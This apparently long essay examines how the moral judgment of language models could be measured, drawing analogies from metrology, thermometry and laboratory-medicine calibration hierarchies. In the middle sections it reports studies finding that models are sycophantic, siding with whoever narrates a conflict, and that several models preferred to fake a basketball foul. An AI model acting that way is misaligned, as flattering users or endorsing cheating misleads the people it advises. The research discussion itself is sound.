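How well a model judges a case depends heavily on how the case is written. MINT Research describes two 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues. In one, language models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics on standard vignettes from published datasets. In the other, which used new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. A sentence such as "the error harmed nobody, and the patient has not been told" already picks out the morally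 relevant facts. A real nurse would more likely describe a long shift, two similar bottles and an argument about the rota, and the model would have to work out which details matter.

Measuring **consistency across equivalent cases** requires no reference answers, but it does require a rule for deciding which cases are equivalent. There is also no settled formula for calculating consistency. The model above gave its usual answer to nine of ten versions, so it scores 90% by that count. Counting the pairs of versions that got the same answer gives 36 out of 45, or 80%. In one study that MINT Research cites, leading models gave consistent answers to only 60–80% of different formulations of the same dilemma.

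Some of this inconsistency has little to do with morality. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models handled rephrased questions about as well as people did, but many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that yes/no verdicts are also affected by the answer word, its printed position and its label. Anyone who defines consistency has to decide whether these effects are part of the measurand or faults of the instrument.

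**Staying within a reasonable range** can't rank two decent models. The result depends on where someone draws the boundary, which in this example means deciding whether silence is acceptable. A model can also score perfectly while telling the nurse on Monday to report the error and on Tuesday to forget about it, as long as both answers are within the range.

### Do they come apart in real models?

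The invented model shows only that the five measurands can differ. It wouldn't matter much which one a standard used if they nearly always moved together in practice, but there is now some evidence that they don't.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared verdicts with the reasons given for them. They selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, a well-known moral benchmark, 100 from each of its five parts. Seven models and three annotators from a pool of five judged each case. In three of the parts, the annotators and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. One list had ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

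The three strongest models matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88.1%). The models' reasons matched people's much less well. Overlap in reasons is the number of principles that both sides chose divided by the number that either side chose. If a person picks harm and promise-keeping and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. Across all the models, the average overlap with people was 0.350 for everyday morality and 0.235 for cases about duties.

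These figures look worse than they are, because the annotators' reasons didn't overlap much either (0.420 and 0.265). Many cases support several reasons. The models also deviated from people in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a real difference. In one case, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all cases of this type, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

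A hospital that looked only at verdicts would have missed this difference, which could matter when the facts change. If the driver had borrowed the car, someone who thinks the car's origin is irrelevant would still reject the excuse, but a model that had objected to the theft might accept it. Machidon and colleagues didn't test this, and they warn that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Their annotators were also few and shared a broadly Central European background.

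De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found a similar gap between consistency and other qualities in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They wanted to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the researchers rewarded the ones it preferred during training.

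After training, the model did much better on a consistency test. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its rate of sycophancy, or siding with whoever is telling the story, barely changed (45.3% before and 44.0% after). It went along with the assumptions in a user's question slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

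The sycophancy result is arguably about consistency too. In this test, a model is sycophantic if it sides with whichever party describes the conflict. Such a model might tell the nurse that reporting was right and tell the colleague that the nurse should have kept quiet. So the training made the model more consistent when the options changed places, but not when the narrator changed. A standard for "consistency" would have to specify which of these it covers, since progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other. The study used one small model and trained each version only once, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems, though the pattern recurred in two variants of the training.

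*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model's general principles fit its judgments of particular cases, using two questionnaires from moral psychology. In the first, respondents rate how relevant abstract considerations, such as fairness or loyalty, are to right and wrong. In the second, they read descriptions of 68 concrete violations, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam, and rate how wrong each one is. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, leading models at the time, completed both questionnaires many times.

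The researchers first checked whether answers about the same moral value were correlated *within* each questionnaire. They used Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the answers are strongly correlated. A common minimum is 0.7.

| | Abstract questionnaire | Concrete questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The models were about as consistent as people, except in Claude's answers to the abstract questions. But the models' abstract answers explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. A model's high score for valuing fairness therefore did little to predict how harshly it judged cheating.

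The comparison may be unfair, because the human figures come from different people, who hold different values, while the models' figures come from repeated runs of the same model. If those runs differ mostly by chance, the abstract answers can predict little. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different models with one another. They gave each model the same abstract questionnaire and also asked it for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. The questionnaire rankings correlated weakly or even negatively with the rankings from the models' behaviour, for moral values as well as for sexism and racism. So the gap probably isn't just a product of how Nunes and colleagues counted their participants. However, GPT-4o rated the advice, and its ratings may account for some of the gap.

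### Vague definitions and contested ones

A standard's makers could try to avoid these problems by writing a more detailed definition. Metrologists do this all the time, and they call the uncertainty that remains when a definition isn't detailed enough *definitional uncertainty*.

Mari (2016), in *Definitional Uncertainty*, describes a supplier who measures the thickness of a sheet of material and ships it to a customer, who measures it again and gets a different figure, although both have perfect instruments. The sheet may have changed on the way, or they may have measured it in different places, since no sheet is perfectly flat. Like the length of the steel rod without a stated temperature, "the thickness of the sheet" doesn't have a single value until someone specifies the position, and perhaps the temperature and humidity too. Mari concludes that a measurand is "a defined, not a given,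 quantity".

Better instruments can't remove this kind of uncertainty. A micrometer that reads to a millionth of a millimetre would only show more exactly how the two places differ. Definitional uncertainty is thus a practical lower limit on the uncertainty of any result, though metrologists haven't settled whether it should also be added to the other components of uncertainty.

Mari also distinguishes uncertainty about a value from uncertainty about what the value belongs to. "The height of someone in this room is 1.80 m" gives a precise value but doesn't identify whose height it is. A moral score of 80.3% from an unnamed panel has the same fault, which more precision wouldn't fix.

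More detail means more work to check the temperature, humidity and position, and the result applies to fewer situations. A measurement that is valid only for one spot on one afternoon may not help a customer who wants to build something from the sheet.

Psychological quantities are harder to define than thickness. Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023) discuss reading comprehension in *Measurement Across the Sciences*. It is unclear whether this includes reading speed, whether readers may look things up on the internet, and whether a blind person who uses text-to-speech software is reading. Mari and his colleagues know of no generally applicable technique for quantifying the uncertainty these questions create.

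The nurse's case is vague, but more detail can fix that. "A medication error that harmed nobody" could mean a vitamin pill given an hour late or ten times the right dose of a strong painkiller that the patient happened to survive. The case also leaves out whether the hospital requires reports and whether the colleague already plans to make one. The makers of a standard can add these details without offending anyone, and then write a second case for the painkiller.

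Other gaps can't be filled without taking a moral position. Suppose the measurand is recognition of morally relevant considerations, and the makers have to decide whether loyalty to a colleague belongs on the list. If they include it, a model that ignores loyalty loses points. If they leave it out, they side with people who think loyalty has no place in decisions about patient safety. Explaining in detail what they mean by loyalty and when it applies would make the definition more precise and help critics see what they object to, but those critics would still disagree with the choice.

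People can also disagree about how to define the sheet's thickness. The customer may want the thickness at the thinnest point, and the supplier may prefer the average. But they can write either definition into the contract without believing it is the one true meaning of thickness. People who argue about loyalty, however, usually think the other side has misunderstood something about morality.

A measurand can be uncontested even when people disagree about the verdict. "The share of this hospital's nurses who choose 'must report' for this exact text" is well defined even if the nurses split evenly, and people with opposite views on the case can accept the same figure. They may still contest the decision to ask nurses rather than patients, or to count verdicts at all.

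The five candidates therefore differ in where the contested choice arises. For agreement with a population or with a distribution, it is the choice of group, and once that is made, fairly ordinary detail completes the definition. The other three each contain a word that calls for moral judgment every time someone applies it: *relevant* considerations, *equivalent* cases, and *reasonable* answers. The first two are therefore easier to turn into a standard, but that doesn't make them better measures of moral judgment, since a well-defined group can have bad views.

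A contested choice about what to measure should not be treated as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose that 60% of nurses and 80% of patients think that the nurse must report the error (invented figures). These are two quantities, each with its own value, and a reference has to be labelled with the one it provides. Combining them into "70%, give or take 10" would describe neither group, and asking more nurses and patients would never narrow the range.

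## How do other sciences anchor quantities that have no independent true value?

Once the makers of a moral test have decided what to measure, they need a reference to check the test against and a way to know that the reference is right. The owner of a kitchen scale has the same problem, because checking the scale takes a known weight and checking the weight takes a better scale. For mass, this chain of checks ends at a constant of nature, but scientists also measure many quantities for which it has no such end.

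Anchoring a quantity is hardest when the quantity is new. Mercury in a glass tube rises as it gets warmer, but finding out how far it rises per degree requires already knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, describes this circularity with two questions: what counts as a measurement of X, and what is X? When there is little theory about X, answering either question seems to require an answer to the other.

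### How thermometers improved without a correct thermometer

Suppose someone fills one glass tube with mercury and another with alcohol, marks both at 0 in melting ice and at 50 in the same warm bath, and divides the space between the marks evenly. In a cooler bath, the mercury might stand at 25 and the alcohol at 23 (invented figures), because the two liquids' expansion rates change differently with temperature. The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands more evenly, because "evenly" has no meaning here until people choose one liquid as the standard. On this view, called conventionalism, the choice of liquid is a matter of convenience, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

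Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, reports that philosophers have since moved away from conventionalism, partly because of Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In Chang's account, people began with their own sense of hot and cold, and trusted the first crude instruments because these rose when things felt warmer. Later they used the instruments to correct that sense. For example, someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into lukewarm water feels two different temperatures, while the instrument shows one. In each such round, which Chang calls an *epistemic iteration*, people use the existing standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

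Experimenters could also choose a fluid without having a correct thermometer. They could build several thermometers with the same fluid and see whether they agreed. If they didn't, the fluid was a poor choice, whatever the true temperature was. According to Tal, scientists in the mid-nineteenth century based their standard on the expansion of air after detailed experiments of this kind. Physicists later came to understand temperature as the average kinetic energy of particles. Uher (2025) explains in *Statistics is not measurement* that this gave them a theoretical reason to expect the volume of certain substances to follow temperature under specified conditions. So people had to choose a convention, but experiments ruled out many of the options.

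### The comparison with ethics

Moral philosophers use a method much like this one, which Rawls named *reflective equilibrium*. People go back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. The nurse might start with the principle that staff should report every error, but also think that nobody needs to report a vitamin pill given an hour late. The nurse could then narrow the principle to errors that might harm someone if they happened again. If the colleague confused two similar bottles, the narrower principle requires a report, but the nurse had been inclined to let the matter go, so the nurse has to revise either the principle or that judgment.

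Thermometry and reflective equilibrium both lack a secure starting point, and both treat a better fit between the parts as progress. But a thermometer's reading did not depend on what the experimenter believed, so it could surprise everyone who used it. In reflective equilibrium, most of the material comes from the people reflecting, so someone who starts with cruel judgments and revises them carefully may end up with a coherent set of cruel principles. Experimenters in different cities could also build air thermometers and find that they agreed, whereas two thoughtful people may reach different equilibria. Ethics has also had no discovery, accepted by nearly everyone, comparable to the link between temperature and kinetic energy.

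The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Moral reflection also draws on facts that can surprise people, such as whether reporting harmless errors prevents harmful ones. A moral realist might add that when people slowly came to agree that slavery is wrong, they made the same kind of correction that scientists made in thermometry.

Still, Tal doubts that successive correction will work for questionnaires about well-being and quality of life, which are much closer to ethics than temperature is. One reason is the philosopher Alexandrova's argument that ethical considerations, which vary with context, help determine whether such a questionnaire covers the right things. Another is McClimans's argument that researchers shouldn't always want uniform questionnaires, because open-ended questions can draw out more relevant information. Both points apply at least as strongly to a test of moral judgment.

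### References that rest on agreement

Metrologists accept some traceability chains that don't have a constant of nature at the top. In a 2018 joint declaration, BIPM, OIML, ILAC and ISO, four international bodies for metrology, accreditation and standardisation, recommend that results normally trace back to the International System of Units (SI), which includes the metre and the kilogram. Where this is "not yet feasible", they accept other references, including "consensus standards". Their examples include hardness scales and the reference standards of the World Health Organization (WHO).

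The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is a simple case. It ranks ten minerals, each of which can scratch the ones before it. A hardness of 7 means "as hard as quartz", because quartz is the seventh mineral. The numbers give only an order, so the step from 7 to 8 needn't be as large as the step from 8 to 9. The choice of these ten minerals is a convention, but two people who have never met can use them and understand each other's results.

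The four bodies accept an agreed standard only if it is clearly described, its results are accepted as fit for their intended use, and suitable comparisons support it. A hospital could easily record how its ethics panel voted on the nurse's question, but it would take much more work to show that the vote is fit for testing an AI adviser and holds up when compared with other panels' votes.

Laboratory medicine has worked out in detail what can serve as the highest reference in a calibration chain. ISO 17511:2020 describes six *calibration hierarchies*, and *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) explains each one. In every hierarchy, laboratories use a reference material to calibrate a measurement procedure, use that procedure to assign a value to the next material, and repeat this until they reach the patient's sample.

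| Hierarchy | What stands at the top | Linked to SI units? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pure substance and reference procedures | Yes |
| 2 | An agreed procedure that defines the measurand | Yes |
| 3 | A procedure that detects part of a molecule, together with a particular calibrator | Yes |
| 4 | A material with an internationally agreed value | No |
| 5 | A protocol for bringing existing tests into line | No |
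| 6 | A manufacturer's own material | No |

The first hierarchy resembles the chain for mass. A laboratory establishes the purity of a substance, then dissolves a weighed amount in a known amount of liquid to get a known concentration. The third is similar, except that the reference procedure detects only a fragment of a large molecule, and the definition of the measurand depends on that fragment.

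The second hierarchy covers enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions in the body. Laboratories measure an enzyme's activity by how fast it drives a reaction, which depends on conditions such as temperature. The same blood sample might show an activity of 40 units at one temperature and 25 at another (invented figures), and both results would be correct. The activity has no single value until someone specifies the conditions, so the measurement procedure is part of the definition of the measurand. Laboratories around the world can compare results because they have agreed on the procedure in detail, including the equipment, reagents and calculation.

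"The share of this hospital's nurses who choose 'must report' for this exact text" is a similar quantity. Changing the wording or the permitted answers produces a different quantity, not a worse measurement of the old one. Any qualified laboratory can repeat the enzyme procedure on the same sample, but another hospital repeating the survey would ask different nurses, so the definition also needs to specify the group and the date.

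The physicist Bridgman proposed in 1927 that every quantity should be defined by the operation that measures it. One problem Tal mentions is that this makes the operation automatically reliable, since a procedure can't give a wrong value for a quantity it defines. The procedure can still be useless, for instance if doctors can't learn anything about a patient's liver from an enzyme result. A carefully run survey of nurses can be useless in the same way if their views are bad.

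### Anchors without SI units

In the fourth hierarchy, there is no reference procedure and no pure substance to weigh. Antibodies in blood are a typical case because the mixture differs from person to person. An international protocol therefore assigns a value to a particular batch of material. This value is a *conventional reference*, meaning that people set it by agreement rather than by linking it to a more basic unit. The best-known examples are WHO's international standards, whose values are in *international units*.

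Suppose that WHO declares a vial of pooled blood plasma to contain 1,000 units (again, invented). A laboratory that finds twice as much in a patient's sample, under the same conditions, reports 2,000 units. The number 1,000 is arbitrary, but once laboratories accept it, they can all report results on the same scale. This works only if their tests respond to the vial as they do to patients' samples, a property called *commutability*. When the vials run low, someone has to measure a new batch against the old one to carry the unit over.

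In the fifth hierarchy, manufacturers follow a *harmonisation protocol* instead of using an agreed reference material of this kind. The protocol specifies how to assign values to a shared set of samples and how to relate each test to those values. In an invented example, three tests give readings of 8, 10 and 12 for the same sample, and the protocol assigns it the average, 10. The first manufacturer then multiplies its readings by 1.25, the second leaves its readings unchanged, and the third multiplies its readings by about 0.83. Each must include the uncertainty of its conversion in the uncertainty of its results.

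Patients benefit because their results no longer depend on which test the hospital uses. But agreement between the tests doesn't show that 10 is correct. If all three tests had read twice as high, they would agree just as well after conversion. The method also works only if the tests differ by the same proportion on other samples, which may not be true.

In the sixth hierarchy, a manufacturer makes its own reference material and chooses the value itself, so results are traceable only to that material. According to Theodorsson, the manufacturer must still document the raw materials and the procedure for assigning values, describe the measurand in enough detail to select equivalent samples for the next batch, and estimate the uncertainty of the values it passes on to its customers. To keep replacement batches consistent, manufacturers often use some samples from the old batch to transfer its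 values to the new one.

Current moral benchmarks mostly resemble the sixth hierarchy in ISO 17511, though this is only an analogy because the standard covers medical tests. Each developer produces its own labels, and nothing connects them to another developer's, so the two hypothetical scores of 80% from earlier weren't comparable.

Many benchmarks would probably not meet even the requirements for a manufacturer's own material. They tend to give each case a single label with no stated uncertainty. They also need replacement batches of cases, because models may learn the published answers in training. Few readers could tell whether 80% on the new cases means the same as 80% on the old ones. A developer could follow the manufacturers' method by having the new labellers judge some of the old cases as well.

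### Choosing a consensus value for antibodies

Moving from private references to a shared one involves choices that no measurement can settle. Patrone, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Antibody Measurements*, faced this problem when they tried to make COVID-19 antibody tests comparable. These tests measure how many antibodies in a blood sample stick to a piece of the virus. The number depends on which piece the test uses, so the "number of bound antibodies" is defined only for a particular test. The reference materials have the same problem, so laboratories may end up expressing one ill-defined quantity in terms of another.

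The team, from NIST, analysed 38 positive samples that six laboratories had measured with different tests. It first expressed each sample's result relative to a reference material. Laboratories usually do this by dividing one reading by the other. The team instead used readings of each sample at several dilutions and worked out how far it had to shift the whole curve to match the curve for the reference. It then looked for a *consensus value* for each sample that all the tests could agree on. Leaving out ordinary measurement noise, the model comes down to

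ln(reading) = ln(consensus value) + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is a bias that depends on the test and the reference but is the same for every sample, and *e* is a deviation specific to one sample on one test. Researchers can estimate *b* from many samples and subtract it, but this correction doesn't remove *e*.

On average, the tests agreed to within a factor of roughly 12 without the correction for *b* and about 2.5 with it. Even after the correction, a sample with a consensus value of 100 might read 40 on one test and 250 on another. The choice of reference material hardly mattered once the correction was made. Replacing WHO's human-derived standard with laboratory-made antibodies typically changed the remaining deviations by less than 5%. Many specialists had believed only pooled human samples would work, and the existing standards of that kind took nearly a year to develop.

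The consensus values also depend on the rule used to choose them. Patrone and colleagues chose the values that made the observed readings most probable, assuming that *e* varies at random. This rule gives more weight to laboratories with less variable results. One laboratory's results varied almost ten times less from day to day than those of the next best, so the consensus values were nearly identical to its readings. The researchers point out that precise results aren't necessarily accurate. A rule that gave every laboratory the same weight would have produced different values.

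Without a link to fundamental constants, they write, "we are forced to choose definitions" of harmonisation and of the consensus value, and other choices could lead to a different "best" standard. They think specialists need to agree on a convention before fully establishing any standards. They also caution that a consensus value is only a typical concentration given the particular tests that went into it, not the total amount of any one kind of antibody.

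The same model helps show what a shared moral reference could and couldn't do. Suppose a hospital's ethicists are stricter than online workers by the same amount on every case. That difference is like *b*, and a simple conversion would remove it. But if the ethicists are stricter about record-keeping and more lenient about white lies to frightened patients, those differences are like *e*, and no general conversion can remove them. Many moral disagreements seem to be of this second kind, although how large each part is remains an open question. The weighting rule would also give the most influence to the panel whose answers varied least, which might simply be the most dogmatic one.

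Antibody researchers also have something to test their convention against. Patrone and colleagues compared the consensus values with results from a test of how well a sample stops the virus from infecting cells. They could then work out how high a consensus value must be for a sample to have a 95% chance of reaching a given blocking strength. This shows that the consensus value carries useful information, although, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that a person is immune. It is much harder to say what a panel's verdict on the nurse's question should predict. One could check whether hospitals that follow the panel's advice have fewer serious errors, but people who value loyalty or honesty for their own sake would not accept that as the only test.

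An earlier group had reported agreement to within a factor of two, which looks better than 2.5, but it had checked its standard on only five samples, four of which had also been used to make the standard. Patrone and colleagues suspect that this made the agreement look better than it was. A moral reference would need to be checked on cases and people that had no part in building it.

### Does this count as measurement?

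Antibodies at least bind physically to other things. Uher thinks psychology has no comparable link between its numbers and what they are supposed to describe, and that statistics can't supply one. A shop finds the weight of apples by putting them on a scale, because weight is a property of the apples. Their price is also a useful number, but it isn't a measurement of the apples. It depends on things like supply and tariffs, and it can change while the apples stay the same.

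Uher sets two conditions for measurement. People must be able to attribute the result only to the quantity being measured, which requires a documented chain from the number back to that quantity. They must also be able to tell how much of the quantity the number stands for, which requires a documented chain from the number to a known reference quantity. In her view, psychological test scores have neither chain. They usually have no unit and get their meaning from comparison with other people's scores.

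A shared set of reference cases might give moral tests something like the second chain, but it wouldn't help with the first. Uher explains why the first is hard to establish for people. A physical instrument responds to the same cause in the same way under the same conditions. In people, one mental process can lead to different behaviour, and different processes can lead to the same behaviour. Three nurses may all say "may stay silent", one out of loyalty, one out of fear of the ward manager and one in the belief that nobody reads the reports. Their answers are identical, so we can't learn their reasons by counting answers.

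People also remember questions they have been asked, so researchers can't check an answer simply by repeating the question. This is a bigger problem for a reference panel than for the AI system under test, because testers can ask a model the same question a thousand times without showing it its earlier answers. But models, too, may reach the same answer through different processes.

*Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (2025), which Uher wrote with eleven co-authors, makes the same case against treating statistical analysis as measurement. Uher rejects proposals by Mari and others to widen the definition of measurement to cover psychology, because calling different activities by the same name doesn't make them comparable.

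Mari and his colleagues had defended their view in two 2018 papers. In one, *The quality of measurement results in terms of the structural features*, Maul, Mari and colleagues admit that measurement in the social sciences differs from physical measurement in three ways: shared standards are mostly missing, definitions are vaguer, and researchers often work out what a property is while they build the instrument for it. But they regard these differences as "historical and contextual rather than essential". The history of thermometry partly supports them, because early thermometers had all three problems. They also think that people trust measurement because they know how much they can rely on a result, so a rough measurement is still a measurement if it comes with an honest statement of its quality.

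In *Intersubjectivity of Measurement Across the Sciences*, Maul, Mari and Wilson try to show what traceability for a human ability would look like. They imagine a series of computer chess players of increasing strength. Anyone could find out how well a person plays by seeing which programs the person can beat, much as one finds a mineral's hardness by scratching it against the Mohs minerals. Human players would make poor standards because they learn and forget, but a program stays the same and is easy to copy.

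For reading comprehension, test questions could take the place of the chess programs. The authors use the Rasch model, in which a person's chance *p* of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *δ*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

If the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and if ability is greater by 1, it is about 73%. When many questions fit the model, different tests made from them can report results on one scale. Maul and colleagues describe three stages, in which a scale depends first on a single test, then on a bank of questions, and finally on no particular test. Large educational testing programmes have reached the second stage at best. In much of the human sciences, researchers build their own tests even when one already exists for the same property. This seems very similar to the sixth hierarchy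 and to current moral benchmarks.

These examples show that a property doesn't have to be physical to have a traceable scale. But chess games have winners and reading questions have correct answers, so both examples contain the ground truth that moral tests lack. Political orientation is a closer comparison. Maul and colleagues discuss it in the first paper and find that its vague definition makes it hard even to say how the measurement is supposed to work.

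Luchetti takes a more hopeful view of the early stages, based on the work of Gustav Fechner, who tried to measure sensations in the nineteenth century. Fechner built on the finding that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is a constant fraction of the stimulus. If someone can just tell 100 g from 102 g (invented figures), they will need about 204 g to notice a difference from 200 g. To turn this into a scale of sensation, Fechner had to assume that human bodies work in broadly the same way, which nobody could test independently at the time. Luchetti considers this a successful first step in a longer process, and notes that every history of measurement includes a stage when people accepted a standard because they agreed on it. But Fechner could tie sensations to weights that everyone could see and handle. Moral judgments have no obvious physical equivalent, and Luchetti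 accepts that most of psychology has the same problem.

The two sides in this dispute differ less over moral scores than they seem to. Maul and colleagues distinguish between measuring a property that causes people's answers and merely summarising facts about them. Socio-economic status, for example, summarises income, education and so on but doesn't cause them, so Maul and colleagues don't count calculating it as measurement. A model's rate of agreement with a panel is also a summary. To turn it into a measurement of the model's moral judgment, someone would have to show that a reasonably stable property of the model produces the matching answers. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on ethics benchmarks match rankings on capability benchmarks more closely than they match rankings on other ethics benchmarks, which suggests that nobody has shown this yet.

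## What could serve as a reference material for moral judgment?

A reference material for moral judgment is a set of moral cases, each with a documented value, that evaluators can use to check an AI model much as they would use known weights to check a kitchen scale. They compare the model's answers with the documented values to predict how well it will answer real questions. The prediction may fail because real questions, such as a nurse's, are worded differently from benchmark cases.

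A reference material can have verdicts as its values, even though verdicts are nominal properties (categories), which strictly speaking cannot be measured. Theodorsson gives the example of a DNA compound with a known sequence, which is also a nominal property. A certificate may express the uncertainty of the sequence as a probability.

### Six requirements

Laboratories expect a certified material, such as blood serum with a known cholesterol concentration, to meet six requirements. Most of these requirements also apply, at least in part, to moral cases.

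| Requirement | For blood serum | For moral cases | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Every vial has the same concentration | Every tester gets the same text | Yes, for copies of one case |
| Stability | The concentration stays within limits until a stated date | The value still describes the panel, and models haven't learned it | In part |
| Assigned value | A concentration | A verdict, a range of verdicts or a group's split | Yes, by convention |
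| Stated uncertainty | A range around the concentration | A range around the group's split | Yes, but not for moral correctness |
| Stated use | Which tests it can calibrate | Which models, users and decisions it suits | Yes |
| Commutability | Tests respond to it as they do to patients' samples | Models respond to it as they do to real questions | Yes, but it is hard to show |

Serum can vary from vial to vial, so its producer has to test samples from the batch. Uniformity is easier for moral cases because copies of a text are identical. But two different cases aren't interchangeable just because they have the same value. People might split 60 to 40 over both the nurse's question and a question about a white lie, with different people in the minority each time.

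Stating an uncertainty makes sense if the reference value is the share of a group that gives each answer. If 6 out of 10 randomly chosen nurses say "must report", the share among all nurses could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If 240 out of 400 say it, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%. Calculations like this don't give the probability that "must report" is morally correct.

Stating the intended use takes almost no effort. A producer might write that a set suits short English-language questions from nurses, and that nobody should use it to approve a model for advising patients.

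### Ways to assign the values

Cases that nearly everyone judges alike seem the safest place to start. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) introduces MoralChoice, a benchmark with 687 such "low-ambiguity" cases. In one, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. The benchmark also has 680 "high-ambiguity" cases, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

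To make the easy cases, the team had GPT-4 write 1,142 scenarios and removed duplicates and incoherent ones. Three paid annotators then judged whether one of the two actions was clearly better, and the team used the majority vote to decide which cases to keep. A majority of three is weak evidence of near-unanimity. If 30% of people think neither action is clearly better, there is a 78% chance that at least two of three randomly chosen annotators will think one of them is.

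Most of the 28 models in the 2023 study chose the common-sense action in the easy cases. Some odd exceptions included a case about faking a foul in basketball, where at least seven models strongly preferred to cheat. So easy cases can reveal faults, but they calibrate only the end of the scale where nearly everyone agrees. Suppose that 99% of people agree on every easy case. One model gives each answer as often as people do, and another always gives the majority's answer. On these cases the two models are almost indistinguishable, because they give the majority's answer 99% and 100% of the time. On a case where people split 60 to 40, the first model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time and the second still gives it every time.

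AI models can favour one value much more consistently than people do. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares people and leading models on ten conflicts between values, with more than 1,200 people for each conflict. On each one, between 52% and 74% of people favoured the majority's value. Where most of the models' answers favoured that same value, 87% to 99% of them did. A benchmark with majority labels would give the models full marks on these conflicts. Recording the full distribution of people's judgments would reveal the difference.

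The hard half of MoralChoice has neither kind of value. Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 cases by hand, had an older OpenAI model extend them to 2,000, and kept 680 after checking them. They designed these cases so that neither action would be clearly preferable, and asked annotators only which moral rules each action broke. In 2023, most models were undecided on them. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 of the hard cases and found that newer ones mostly favour the action that follows the rules. The benchmark doesn't include people's own judgments, so it can't show whether this brought models closer to people. Sauter and Schirmer had to survey 132 people themselves, on just 20 cases. They list the best match from each provider, and GPT-4o mini came closest of these, agreeing with people on 65% of the cases.

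It is becoming harder to find out what crowds think, because many benchmarks recruit people through online platforms, where some participants now let AI answer for them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses may be compromised, and evidence that 3–7% can be enough to distort a result. The first range is so wide that the true share remains largely unknown. If AI wrote many of the answers, comparing a model with these participants partly means comparing it with other models.

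**Expert panels** can assign reference values that are more detailed than a verdict. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 cases. The best models met about 60–70% of the criteria, weighted by importance. Lazar's team found that some criteria were ambiguous, and scores rose significantly when it removed them, so part of the models' apparent error came from the reference. The team also found that models wrote clearer criteria than the philosophers did, but if models wrote the reference, they would be helping to set the standard used to evaluate models.

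The last option is a **panel that deliberates first**. Its members get the same facts about the hospital, discuss the case and then vote, which can remove disagreements about the facts. But the members influence one another, so ten votes after discussion contain less independent information than ten separate answers. If one panel moves from 6–4 to 9–1 (invented figures), a second panel with a different persuasive member might move the other way. Researchers would need several independent panels to estimate this uncertainty.

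For the nurse's question, the full distribution of answers from a named group seems the best assigned value, because a single verdict can be derived from it later, but the distribution can't be recovered from a single verdict. A vote taken after deliberation measures something different and should be listed separately on the certificate.

Some studies don't need reference values. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses 100 author-written scenarios, which no panel validated, only to test whether models agree with themselves and with one another. That is a sensible use of such scenarios, but they can't be used for calibration.

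### Commutability

Suppose a model recommends reporting 10 percentage points more often than the panel does on the reference cases (all figures are invented). A hospital could correct for this by subtracting 10 points. The correction works if the model is also 10 points above the panel on real questions. If the model is 10 points below the panel on real questions, the correction doubles the error to 20 points. The reference cases are commutable if the relation between the model's recommendations and the panel's is the same on them as on real questions.

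Laboratory medicine shows how badly a reference material can fail. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* compared several candidate reference materials with patients' samples. The control materials from an existing quality programme failed for every test, with biases from −83% to 944%. Pig serum also failed, but pooled serum from human patients worked for all the tests.

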